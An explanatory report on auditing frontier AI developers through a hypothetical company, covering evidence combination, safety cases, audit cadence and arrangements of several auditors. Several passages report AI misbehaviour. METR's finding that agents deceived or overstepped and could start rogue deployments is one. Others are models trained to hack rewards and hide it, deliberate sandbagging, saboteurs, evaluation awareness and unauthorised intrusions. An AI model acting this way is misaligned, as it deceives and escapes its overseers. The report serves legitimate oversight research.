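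*Integrating Statistical and Non-Statistical Audit Evidence Using Belief Functions* (Srivastava and Shafer, 1993) applies this to a company's inventory, recorded as 1,000 items worth $500,000. After studying the accounting controls and making some broad comparisons, the auditors assign 0.7 belief to the recorded value being materially correct. They have no evidence against it, so the other 0.3 stays uncommitted. They want a total belief of 0.91 before they sign.

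When neither piece of evidence counts against the claim, the rule for combining two beliefs, a and b, is:

combined belief = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The sample therefore has to supply another 0.7, because 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.91. Srivastava and Shafer calculate that this takes 72 items. In their example, the auditors count and value these items and find an average of $485, close enough to $500 to support the recorded value, but only with a belief of 0.43. The combined belief is then only 1 − 0.3 × 0.57, or 0.83, so the auditors can refuse a clean opinion, ask the company to adjust its figure, or examine more items.

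Marlpit's lead has a similar task. The governance review resembles the study of controls, the 299 cases resemble the sample, and the method puts both on one scale. A belief of 0.83 with 0.17 uncommitted means that the auditors have no evidence against the claim but less evidence for it than they wanted. It doesn't mean there is a 17% chance that the claim is false.

The method works less well when specialists' findings conflict. Suppose the governance review supports the claim with a belief of 0.7, while a technical test counts against it with a belief of 0.6. The general rule, Dempster's rule, multiplies the two and finds 0.42 of the total belief committed to the claim being both true and false. It discards that portion and scales up the rest, which leaves 0.48 for the claim, 0.31 against it and 0.21 uncommitted. These final figures don't show how large the conflict was, yet the conflict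 is what the lead most needs to investigate. The reviewers may have read about one version of the filter while the evaluators tested another.

Dempster's rule also requires independent evidence, so the attached files cause the same problem as before. Srivastava (2010) presents belief functions and Bayesian updating as two frameworks for the same kind of reasoning in auditing and information security. Which framework the lead uses matters less than whether they have counted the same observation twice.

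### Structured safety arguments

A safety case is a structured argument for a claim about a system's safety. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined an argument that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Its two smaller claims are that the system would not make conventional attackers more effective and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

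In a method called Assurance 2.0, people search for "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Barrett and colleagues want some of these people to come from outside the developer, with the explicit goal of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

For Marlpit, the claim about biological weapons holds only if all of these are true:

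- the filter blocks dangerous answers;
- every subscriber's conversation goes through the filter, including any attached files;
- the settings that the evaluators tested were in use all year;
- no subscriber's account receives the pharmaceutical version.

The evaluators' 299 cases bear mainly on the first item. The change records bear on the third, and login records may help with the fourth. Nobody has evidence about attached files, and this gap is a defeater for the second item.

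This layout prevents a mistake that is easy to make with the Bayesian table. Multiplying likelihood ratios for the whole claim lets a strong result on one part hide the absence of evidence on another. The evaluators could run 30,000 typed questions and calculate that the probability of a gap is close to zero, even though a subscriber could still bypass the filter by attaching a file.

A safety case is also demanding if the lead wants to state overall confidence as a number. Barrett and colleagues found that, for a fragment of the cyber argument with just seven parts, 95% confidence in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each part, for the same reason that the evaluators needed more than 95% in each of their four conclusions. They expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for judgements about uncertain future events. Their calculation assumes that all seven parts must be true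 and that doubts about them are independent. Using several different arguments for the same claim could give higher confidence, because the others would still support the claim if one failed.

Barrett and colleagues also propose using language models as the experts in a Delphi exercise, where a panel gives estimates and revises them after seeing other members' reasoning. Anyone could repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning, which is an advantage, but Kohli's results suggest that the models' estimates might also agree for bad reasons.

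The three methods fit together reasonably well. Marlpit's lead should probably start with the safety argument, because it shows which evidence bears on which part. Bayesian updating suits the parts where auditors can measure how often their tests miss a planted problem. For parts that rest on a few documents and somebody's judgement, stating how much belief remains uncommitted is more honest than giving a precise probability.

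### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, combines evidence about whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR a wide range of non-public information and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

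METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its facts into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence for each.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, company information on how staff use agents | Agents could finish some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth |
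| Motive: would they attempt harm? | Public and privately reported incidents, cheating in METR's own tests, the incentives in training | Agents routinely deceived or overstepped to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no egregious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Company information on monitoring, experiments on misleading reasoning, a METR researcher's work inside Anthropic | Monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality |

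METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. For example, the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

A rogue deployment needs all three conditions, so strong evidence that one is missing is enough for reassurance. METR's reassurance about robust deployments depends on the agents' limited abilities, and it would hold even if the evidence on motive were poor. In the seven-part cyber argument, by contrast, a failure in any part defeats the claim. The drawback of METR's approach is that it relies on a single condition, and abilities were improving quickly.

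METR also gave different weight to different kinds of evidence. It gave little weight to benchmarks meant to measure a model's propensity for bad behaviour, and more to real incidents. It counted noteworthy absences of evidence too. An absence is informative only if somebody would have noticed and reported the problem had it occurred, which is why access to privately reported incidents was valuable.

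METR acknowledges limits to the exercise. Any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. It says that nothing else it redacted was important to those conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the text, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments.

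METR also wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Silent exit seems the most serious of these limits for anyone combining evidence. If companies with worse facts to report are more likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole, and readers cannot correct for this because they don't know whether anyone left. Redaction is less worrying because METR saw the facts before it reached its conclusions, though readers still have to trust its judgement about which redactions mattered. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, but it stands by its conclusions.

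### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence for it

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

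Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was that this was unlikely (less than a 50% chance). An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so that answer is much weaker evidence than a reader might think.

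The survey had other problems. Employees were told in it that their answers would help decide whether to rule out a dangerous level of capability, and its key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on them, but following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey. Anthropic's report counted one of the five among those who thought the model fell short, although this person never directly answered the question. METR listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

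METR also questioned the argument, because ruling out full automation of AI research does not rule out a large acceleration, for instance if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences without explicitly arguing for this. METR thought the assumption was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. An audit team with more kinds of specialist could have investigated it further.

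METR agreed with the conclusion anyway because it had evidence from elsewhere. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of science. Anthropic had also given METR some helpful non-public information, but METR still needed the outside evidence. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

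For each main claim, METR rated the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement with the claim. Separate ratings let METR report that the survey was weak while still agreeing with the claim, so it didn't suggest a danger it didn't believe in. Marlpit's lead could copy this format.

Evidence gathered after release can support a conclusion about the model, but it cannot support the decision to release it, because the people who decided did not have that evidence. If Marlpit promised to launch only with adequate proof of safety, six months without incident after the launch would not show that it kept the promise.

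One limit of the review itself is that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. In the event, it made no redactions.

### Experiments on pooling audit work

Researchers have tested how well auditors combine findings by planting a problem in an AI model and asking people or AI agents to find it. These experiments involve only technical evidence, so the auditors don't read meeting minutes or interview anyone.

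In the 2025 auditing game mentioned earlier, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that the team that failed had no access to the training data. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate.

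People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic gave them the same game. An agent working alone under realistic conditions solved it 13% of the time and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and used a further process to pool their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

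That is a large gain, though less than it might seem. Four independent attempts with a 13% success rate would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so the pooled system did about as well as four separate attempts checked by someone who could recognise a correct answer. The researchers had also used the same puzzle while developing the agents, which may have inflated both figures.

Pooling findings also worked well in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), where five AI models looked for faults in the tasks of a scientific benchmark. The best single model found 13 of the 24 known issues (54.2%). Together, the five found 20 (83.3%), and each model found some that the others missed. Checking 50 tasks with all five models cost under $15.

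This seems to conflict with Kohli's finding that nine models are worth only about two, but the two studies combined the models' work differently. Kohli's judges voted, so a model that was right alone was outvoted by eight that were wrong. In the benchmark audit, one model was enough to put an issue on the list. Marlpit's lead should likewise keep any serious finding that even one specialist reports, at least until somebody has checked it. This will produce more false alarms, because a combined list also includes everybody's mistakes.

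Auditors can also lose evidence when they summarise it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind game with five versions of a Claude model, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, though not to hide it. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which versions were saboteurs.

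The human and the agent together got all five right. The agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual transcripts, the agent had almost always described the sabotage correctly, but it left those notes out of the overall summary, and the scores did not stand out among those for many milder oddities. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

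An average would hide such a problem at Marlpit too. Suppose the evaluators rate the danger of 2,100 conversations from 0 to 10. If 2,095 score 2 and five score 10, the average is 2.02. The lead should therefore ask every specialist for a summary and for their few worst cases in full.

Extra evidence can make an auditor less successful. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs when its only tool was ordinary chat, and in 30.9% when it could also read the results of an earlier automated audit.

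The earlier audit helped with some behaviours. The agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the earlier results questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from their reading. The best tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

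Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool finds good evidence but the agent using it may still not reach the right answer. In one case, the earlier audit plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the agent read this as flattery and missed the behaviour. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and stronger agents or human experts may do better. Still, it is probably wise to let Marlpit's evaluators form their own view before they read the governance reviewers' findings.

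Contradictory evidence is even harder to combine. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as switching languages. The team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones.

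The probes had correctly pointed to deception in one model, but they also raised false alarms, and the team could not tell which readings to trust. The team relied too heavily on the transcripts, where the honest models' odd habits looked suspicious. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues warn that results from one team and ten models, including those in a practice game, cannot establish a general detection rate.

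The most effective method was to train each model on one correct answer to a test question. This always restored the full performance of the models that had been deliberately underperforming, but it sometimes improved the others too, so it was more useful for restoring performance than for detecting deliberate underperformance. An auditor who only needs to know how capable Marlpit's model is could use this method without first deciding whether the model had been underperforming on purpose.

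## How long audit findings stay valid

An audit report describes a company as it was when the auditors looked, but people keep reading it for months. Marlpit's combined conclusion about biological weapons rests on findings about the release committee, the account software and the model, and these go out of date at different speeds. The committee may work the same way for years, while engineers may change the account software every few months. The model's answers can change overnight if Marlpit releases a new version or somebody publishes a way around its safeguards.

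A conclusion that needs all three findings fails as soon as one of them does. Suppose that six months after the audit, the governance finding has a 95% chance of still holding, the account software finding 80%, and the model finding 40%. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 30%. Reconfirming the model finding would raise this to 76%, while reconfirming the governance finding would raise it only to 32%.

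### Models, systems and governance

In their paper on internal audit, Gomez and colleagues compare how quickly different audits lose value and how often companies might repeat them.

| What the auditors examine | How fast findings lose value | Why | Frequency that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fast | New jailbreaks, prompting methods and model designs | Quarterly or twice a year |
| Surrounding systems | Medium | Logging, access control and monitoring change more slowly than models | Yearly for stable controls, more often or continuously for the rest |
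| Governance | Slow | Companies seldom change who makes decisions | Yearly |
| All three together | Slow | One layer can reveal or make up for decay in another | A mixture |

The last row and the 30% above describe different situations, so they don't conflict. A combined audit goes out of date slowly if the layers back each other up, as when good monitoring would catch whatever a weakened filter lets through. But if the claim needs every layer to work, as Marlpit's does, the combined conclusion goes out of date at least as soon as the first of its parts.

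A finding that stays valid for a long time may still be weak evidence of safety. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor could have confirmed every year that the policies existed.

Yearly audits are standard for high-risk areas in other industries. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major frontier AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases would come out between yearly audits. Governance can also change quickly when a company grows, because new teams may not follow the old reporting lines.

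### Three cadences

In their paper on assurance levels, Brundage and others propose three ways to keep an audit current. Auditors would review governance periodically, because it changes slowly. They would carry out a further review after a release or an incident. Automated monitoring would cover behaviour that changes too fast for people to keep re-examining.

At Marlpit, the lead's governance reviewers might return every January. The evaluation and biosecurity firms would return for each new model, and software would check the filter settings every hour. Some schemes also repeat technical work at fixed intervals, such as the quarterly retesting under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

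A fixed schedule lets a developer prepare for an audit. Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer could curate its documents or influence how staff behave before a visit. They suggest unannounced spot checks, which inspectors already use in food and drug manufacturing. However, a developer may struggle to arrange vetting, secure laptops and interviews at short notice.

Triggered reviews also take time. According to Gomez and colleagues, a rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. If Marlpit released a major model every 110 days, the results of an eight-week review would arrive about halfway to the next release. The evaluators should therefore have their tests ready before the release.

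### Validity conditions

Validity conditions are the facts that must stay true for a finding to keep applying. The lead should write them into the finding. For example, a finding might read, "In December, evaluators typed 299 dangerous biology requests into Marlpit's website. The December model, with its filter blocking any answer that scored above 0.3 for danger, gave no dangerous answers." The validity conditions here are the model version, the safeguard setting and the deployment route (how users reach the model).

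Marlpit then makes three changes.

| Change | Condition it affects | Status of the finding | What the lead does |
|---|---|---|---|
| In January, Marlpit lowers the filter threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 | Safeguard setting | Stands | Confirms that the filter calculates scores as before |
| In February, Marlpit adds a phone app with the same model and filter | Deployment route | Downgraded | Limits the finding to the website until someone tests the app |
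| In March, Marlpit replaces the model | Model version | Lapses | Commissions 299 new cases |

The January change breaks a condition as written, but the stricter filter withholds everything that the old one did, so the 299 cases would still be clean. This reasoning would fail if the agent reworded blocked answers and tried again, because the new wording might get through. The lead needs an engineer to confirm that the agent doesn't do this.

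In February the finding still applies in full to the website. For the app it is only a reason for optimism, because nobody has checked that the app sends every answer through the filter. An engineer could check the connection and the evaluators could run 50 cases. If none failed, the result would rule out a failure rate above about 5.8%, compared with 1% for the website.

After the March change, the finding can no longer be used as evidence about the current product, even if the new model is safer. The finding is still true of December, and a state attorney general investigating that month could rely on it.

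The lead should compare each change with the configuration that the evaluators tested, not with last week's version. Otherwise Marlpit could raise the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 in 30 steps of 0.01, each of which looks harmless.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, uses a register in which each item of evidence has an owner, a review date and a list of the exact components it depends on, including the model, prompts, tools and permissions. The register also records how critical each dependency is. When a component changes, the response depends on how critical the dependency is and how large the change is. The owner may only need to record the change, a person may need to confirm that the evidence still holds, or the evaluators may need to test again.

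A register works only if somebody notices that a model has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit of language models and found that the results for one model had changed within a year under the same name. No provider had a duty to tell the auditor. Providers that disclosed changes did so on a website, so an auditor who looked only at the model's responses would not have known. In both cases that the researchers could check, the provider had not kept to its own notice period.

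This could affect Marlpit without its knowledge. Suppose its filter relies on a language model rented from another company. If that company updated the model, the threshold would still be 0.3, but an answer that used to score 0.4 might now score 0.2. Marlpit could detect this by sending the filter the same 100 answers every week and comparing the scores.

### Why there is no agreed threshold for a material change

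A change is material if it would alter a reader's decision, so whether it is material depends on the reader and the claim. Marlpit's phone app matters to someone worried about dangerous biology answers, but probably not to someone worried about stolen weights.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effects. The environment variable that METR found at Anthropic was a tiny setting with serious effects. A new model might behave almost exactly like the old one on biology questions. To find out whether a change is material, evaluators may have to run the tests that a threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

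Some changes also happen outside the company. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests retesting after significant system changes, such as new tools or further training, and when other people's research lets users get more out of an existing model. Marlpit could leave its product unchanged while someone else publishes free software that makes Marlpit's agent far better at planning laboratory work. All three conditions in the December finding would still hold, but the finding would be less useful. It is hard to decide which changes are significant.

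Even when a trigger is well defined, auditors depend on the developer to report it. Charnock and colleagues note that many triggers are visible only inside the company, and that the developer and auditors may disagree about whether one justifies a new review.

Aviation avoids part of this problem by putting the burden of proof on the applicant. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) examines DO-330, a standard for software tools used in building aircraft systems. If a change affects how a tool's output supports the safety case, the tool needs a new approval. The old approval carries over only once the applicant has shown that the change has no such effect. The paper found no AI governance instrument that states when its claims expire, so in practice readers treat those claims as permanent.

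Auditors could adopt the aviation rule without first agreeing on a threshold. If Marlpit changed its filter settings 40 times a year and needed half a day to justify each change, the rule would require 20 person-days of work a year. That seems reasonable for a biology filter, but it would be excessive for cosmetic changes such as the colour of a button. The lead and Marlpit would still have to agree on which components the rule covers.

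### Using monitoring to test the audit

Monitoring can test a finding as well as keep it up to date. The December test amounts to a prediction that the agent will give dangerous answers to fewer than 1% of dangerous requests, and monitoring can show whether this is true of requests from real subscribers.

Suppose Marlpit logs 4,000 dangerous biology requests in the month after the test, and the biosecurity firm reads a random 1,000 of them along with the agent's answers. If the prediction is right, the firm should find about ten dangerous answers at most, but it finds 25. With a true failure rate of 1%, fewer than one in 10,000 such samples would contain 25 or more, so the prediction is almost certainly wrong for these requests.

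The lead then needs to find out whether the finding expired or was never a good guide to real use. If the model, filter and route are the same as in December, perhaps real subscribers ask cleverer questions than the evaluators did, or the agent recognised the test. In either case the evaluators need better questions, because testing more often with the same 299 would not fix the problem.

A month of monitoring that finds no problems is harder to interpret. A person who gets a working method for growing a virus has no reason to tell Marlpit, and any harm may come much later, without any evidence connecting it to the agent. Some use is never logged, such as work on researchers' own laptops or a thief's use of stolen weights. Even in developers' own tests, failures can go unnoticed at first. Charnock and colleagues report that this happened in the three Anthropic incidents, in which models under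 test broke into other organisations' systems.

Rare failures may also not occur during monitoring. If subscribers make 50,000 dangerous requests a year and the agent fails on one in 100,000, there is about a 61% chance that it gives no dangerous answers in a given year. If the monitoring software catches only half of such answers, the chance that the log shows none rises to 78%. A year with no logged failures is therefore weak evidence against a rare failure that could be serious.

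### Continuous assurance of agents

Agents make this harder because they can change while in use, for instance by storing new information in memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that an agent may no longer behave as it did when the developer approved it. It recommends checking for such drift independently of the agent instead of relying on the agent's own reports.

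Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose a method for continuous assurance. They borrow the term "posture" from cybersecurity, where companies replaced some periodic checklists with software that continually compares the state of their defences with set limits. TAIP turns a legal requirement into a specific claim, then links the claim to a risk, a control and the evidence that the control works. Software converts evidence from different tools into a pass or a fail, then combines these results into a status for the claim, the system and finally the whole organisation.

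At Marlpit, the claim might be that every answer to a subscriber goes through the biology filter. One tool would check the settings each hour, and another would send test requests through the website and the app. If the app test failed, the claim would fail at once, and the lead would not have to wait until January to find out.

The evidence for TAIP is thin. Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen existing frameworks on a benchmark they designed and found that none was ready for this kind of continuous assurance. TAIP reached the "posture-ready" level on the same benchmark, which is unsurprising because they designed TAIP too. They also mapped the Australian government's AI guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. This is evidence that people can break real rules into checkable claims. In neither exercise did they measure how often TAIP would catch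 a failing control or raise a false alarm.

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a different prototype and acknowledges the same gap. Its tests do not estimate detection coverage, false positives or time to recovery. It also warns that an AI agent that audits other agents can suffer the same drift and tool failures. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026), which draws on TAIP, therefore examines whether the auditing tools themselves remain fit for use after a change of model or policy.

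Until someone measures these error rates, Marlpit's lead can use such software to detect changes but should not treat a series of passes as a conclusion. A pass-or-fail result also discards detail, since an agent that barely refuses a dangerous request would get the same pass as one that refuses firmly.

### When specialists need to be present

Most of these measures start once a product is finished. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that this is too late for some of the most serious risks. The Hugging Face incident arose well before a final version existed to test, and a model in internal use could do other harm, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Tests of the final version also leave out the controls around the model, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

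This argument about timing is hard to dispute, because no test can prevent an incident that has already happened. But it does not follow that outsiders on site would have caught the problem. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, arrived at OpenAI only after the incident.

Problems may also become harder to detect as training continues. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers a model that covertly pursues its own goals. Testers would miss this in the final version only if the model was good at choosing when to misbehave and they could not understand its reasoning. Both might be true by the end of training even if the model had reasoned openly about its goals halfway through. Apollo thinks such models are probably easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain.

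Some evidence suggests that relevant behaviour changes during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% as reinforcement learning went on. They also describe a model that Anthropic trained to seek rewards. Automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in this model, but it showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

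For Marlpit, this means that the evaluation firm should agree on its access before training begins, so that Marlpit keeps the intermediate versions of the model. Apollo proposes starting with tests that the developer runs on those versions, sending the results to the evaluator. With more access, evaluators could inspect the training data and review the developer's decisions, including what staff saw when something went wrong and how they responded. Reviewing those decisions depends on notes made at the time. If Marlpit's engineers saw the model planning to deceive them and trained it on politer reasoning, the finished model might look fine, and without such notes nobody outside Marlpit would know why.

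The obvious objection is the amount of staff time required. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, with six people for four months, would take about 104 person-weeks if they all worked full time. That is half the effort of Marlpit's entire six-month audit, and it covers only one kind of risk. Apollo replies that work during training can run in parallel and need not delay a release. This answers the concern about delay, but the work would still need as many evaluators. Apollo also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in this debate.

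Keeping evaluators independent is the harder problem, because people who share an office with a company's staff for a year may come to see things as the company does, and they depend on it for access. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' off-site colleagues periodically review the findings. They also suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor, to protect trade secrets. Marlpit's lead would want a similar restriction on joining Marlpit itself, to protect independence.

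A host can keep considerable control over an audit, as OpenAI's terms show. According to statements that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make the models safer, but people who help fix a training run should not also certify it.

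These objections favour limiting who is on site and for how long. Marlpit's governance reviewers can visit yearly, and its biosecurity firm can come for each release. Only the evaluators who study training and internal use need to be on site during development, and even they could begin with tests that Marlpit runs for them. Charnock and colleagues would go further and make embedded assessments continuous, with public reports at least quarterly, because internal systems change quickly. They accept periodic reviews, with follow-up after major changes, as a stopgap where there are too few evaluators.

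## How several auditors can be arranged around one company

Marlpit's lead firm chose its three specialists and receives everything they find. A developer can instead bring in outsiders one by one and let them report separately, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done this year. The difference matters most when no single auditor would recognise a problem from its own findings.

Suppose the biosecurity firm finds that Marlpit's pharmaceutical version will explain how to make a certain virus spread more easily. It rates this as acceptable because only vetted scientists are supposed to use that version. The security firm finds in the access-control records that sales staff gave 40 trial logins to possible customers who supplied only an email address. It rates this as minor because a trial login can't reach any weights. Each rating is reasonable, but together the findings mean that anyone with an email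 address may be able to get the method.

The chance that somebody puts the two findings together depends partly on which of four arrangements Marlpit uses.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditors | Who sees all the evidence | Who signs | Who should notice a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead with subcontractors | The company chooses the lead, which chooses the specialists | The lead | The lead | The lead |
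| Consortium or joint audit | The company, or the firms choose one another | Every member, if they agree to share | All members, on one report | Every member |
| Linked certifications | The company, from qualified firms | Perhaps only the company | Each certifier, on its own certificate or report | Whoever designed the link between the standards |
| Separate evaluators with no lead | The company | Only the company | Each evaluator, on its own report | Nobody outside the company |

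### A lead with subcontractors

With a lead in charge, the same people see both findings about the pharmaceutical version, but they can still miss the connection between them. If the lead's own reviewers and the three specialist firms each record 30 findings, there are 5,400 pairs of findings from different firms, which is more than anyone will discuss.

The lead can greatly shorten the search by asking each specialist to write down what each of its "acceptable" ratings depends on. The biosecurity firm would write that its rating depends on only vetted scientists being able to log in. The lead would then check the other firms' findings for anything about who can log in, and find the 40 trial accounts.

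Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk AI system needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. In some cases a notified body, an assessment organisation approved by a national authority, has to carry out the check. The developer can usually choose which notified body to hire.

The notified body first assesses the developer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. It also examines the technical documentation for the AI system. If the developer's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests itself, and it can get access to the trained model when other ways of checking have failed. After issuing its certificates, the body periodically audits the quality system. The developer must also get the body's approval for any change that could affect whether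 the product complies.

Article 33 of the Act lets a notified body subcontract parts of this work but makes it fully responsible for what the subcontractors do. The body must make sure they meet the same requirements it does, inform the national authority, and keep records of their qualifications and work for five years after the subcontract ends. Under Article 31, the body also needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate work that others do for it, so it can't simply attach a specialist's report to its own.

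Article 33 lets the body subcontract only if the developer agrees. There are good reasons for this, such as protecting trade secrets, but a developer could use it to keep out a specialist it finds too thorough. The body could then refuse to issue a certificate, if it was willing to lose the client.

The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed this year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as biometric identification and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

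Many high-risk systems will never be checked by a notified body, because the Act lets developers assess most stand-alone uses themselves, including tools for hiring and credit scoring. Marlpit's general-purpose agent would probably not need a notified body either, because the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models don't involve them. So the EU offers a useful template for organising Marlpit's audit but doesn't require Marlpit to be audited.

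### A consortium or joint audit

In a joint audit, two or more firms plan the work together and sign one report. A consortium may include many firms with different skills, like the "dream teams" Brundage described.

METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research recently spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But both organisations specialise in AI safety, and the work was a red-teaming exercise, so it doesn't show whether a virologist, an accountant and a security engineer could agree on a conclusion about a whole company. No one seems to have tried that at a frontier developer yet.

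A joint audit would help Marlpit because the security firm would have to sign a report that calls the pharmaceutical version acceptable, which gives it a reason to read the justification. It would see the words "only vetted scientists" and might remember the trial logins.

Shared responsibility can also make each firm less careful. As an invented example, suppose a firm that knew it was solely responsible would make the connection 60% of the time. Two such firms working independently would both miss it only 16% of the time. But if each relies on the other and its own chance falls to 35%, both miss it about 42% of the time, slightly more often than the 40% for one firm alone. The firms can reduce this danger by naming one person to answer for each claim, which makes the joint audit somewhat more like an audit with a lead.

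The firms also need permission to show each other what they find, and it is better to settle this in the first contract. If Marlpit signs a separate confidentiality agreement with each firm, the firms may not discover until the last week that they can't exchange drafts. They should also agree on how to publish a disagreement, because otherwise they may all sign wording so cautious that it hides the disagreement.

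### Linked certifications

A company can collect several certificates or reports that complement each other instead of commissioning one audit. The AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and AIUC (the company behind the AIUC-1 standard) now offer such a pair. According to Desai, it combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, which adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

SOC 2 is an examination in which an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Business customers already ask for these reports, so pairing them with AI tests adds to something many companies buy anyway. If the tests were quarterly, the latest technical results would be about six weeks old on average, compared with six months if they were yearly.

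The two parts can easily miss the weakness at Marlpit. The SOC 2 examiner might sample the trial logins and confirm that sales staff followed the company's procedure for issuing them. The agent tester might use a vetted scientist's account and confirm that the pharmaceutical version behaves as intended. Both checks would pass, and repeating the agent tests every quarter would give the same result.

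The dates may not match either. If a SOC 2 report covers January to June and sales staff begin handing out trial logins in July, the tests in September can still pass because they assume that access controls work as the report describes, when they no longer do.

The link is stronger if one firm does both parts, or if the agent tester has to read the SOC 2 examiner's exceptions and say which affect the tests. Someone has to write that requirement before the audit, and it will cover only the kinds of connection that person anticipated. Certificates are therefore best for common, well-understood risks across many companies. Desai calls the AICPA and AIUC offering a promising step but warns that stronger methods alone can't guarantee credible results.

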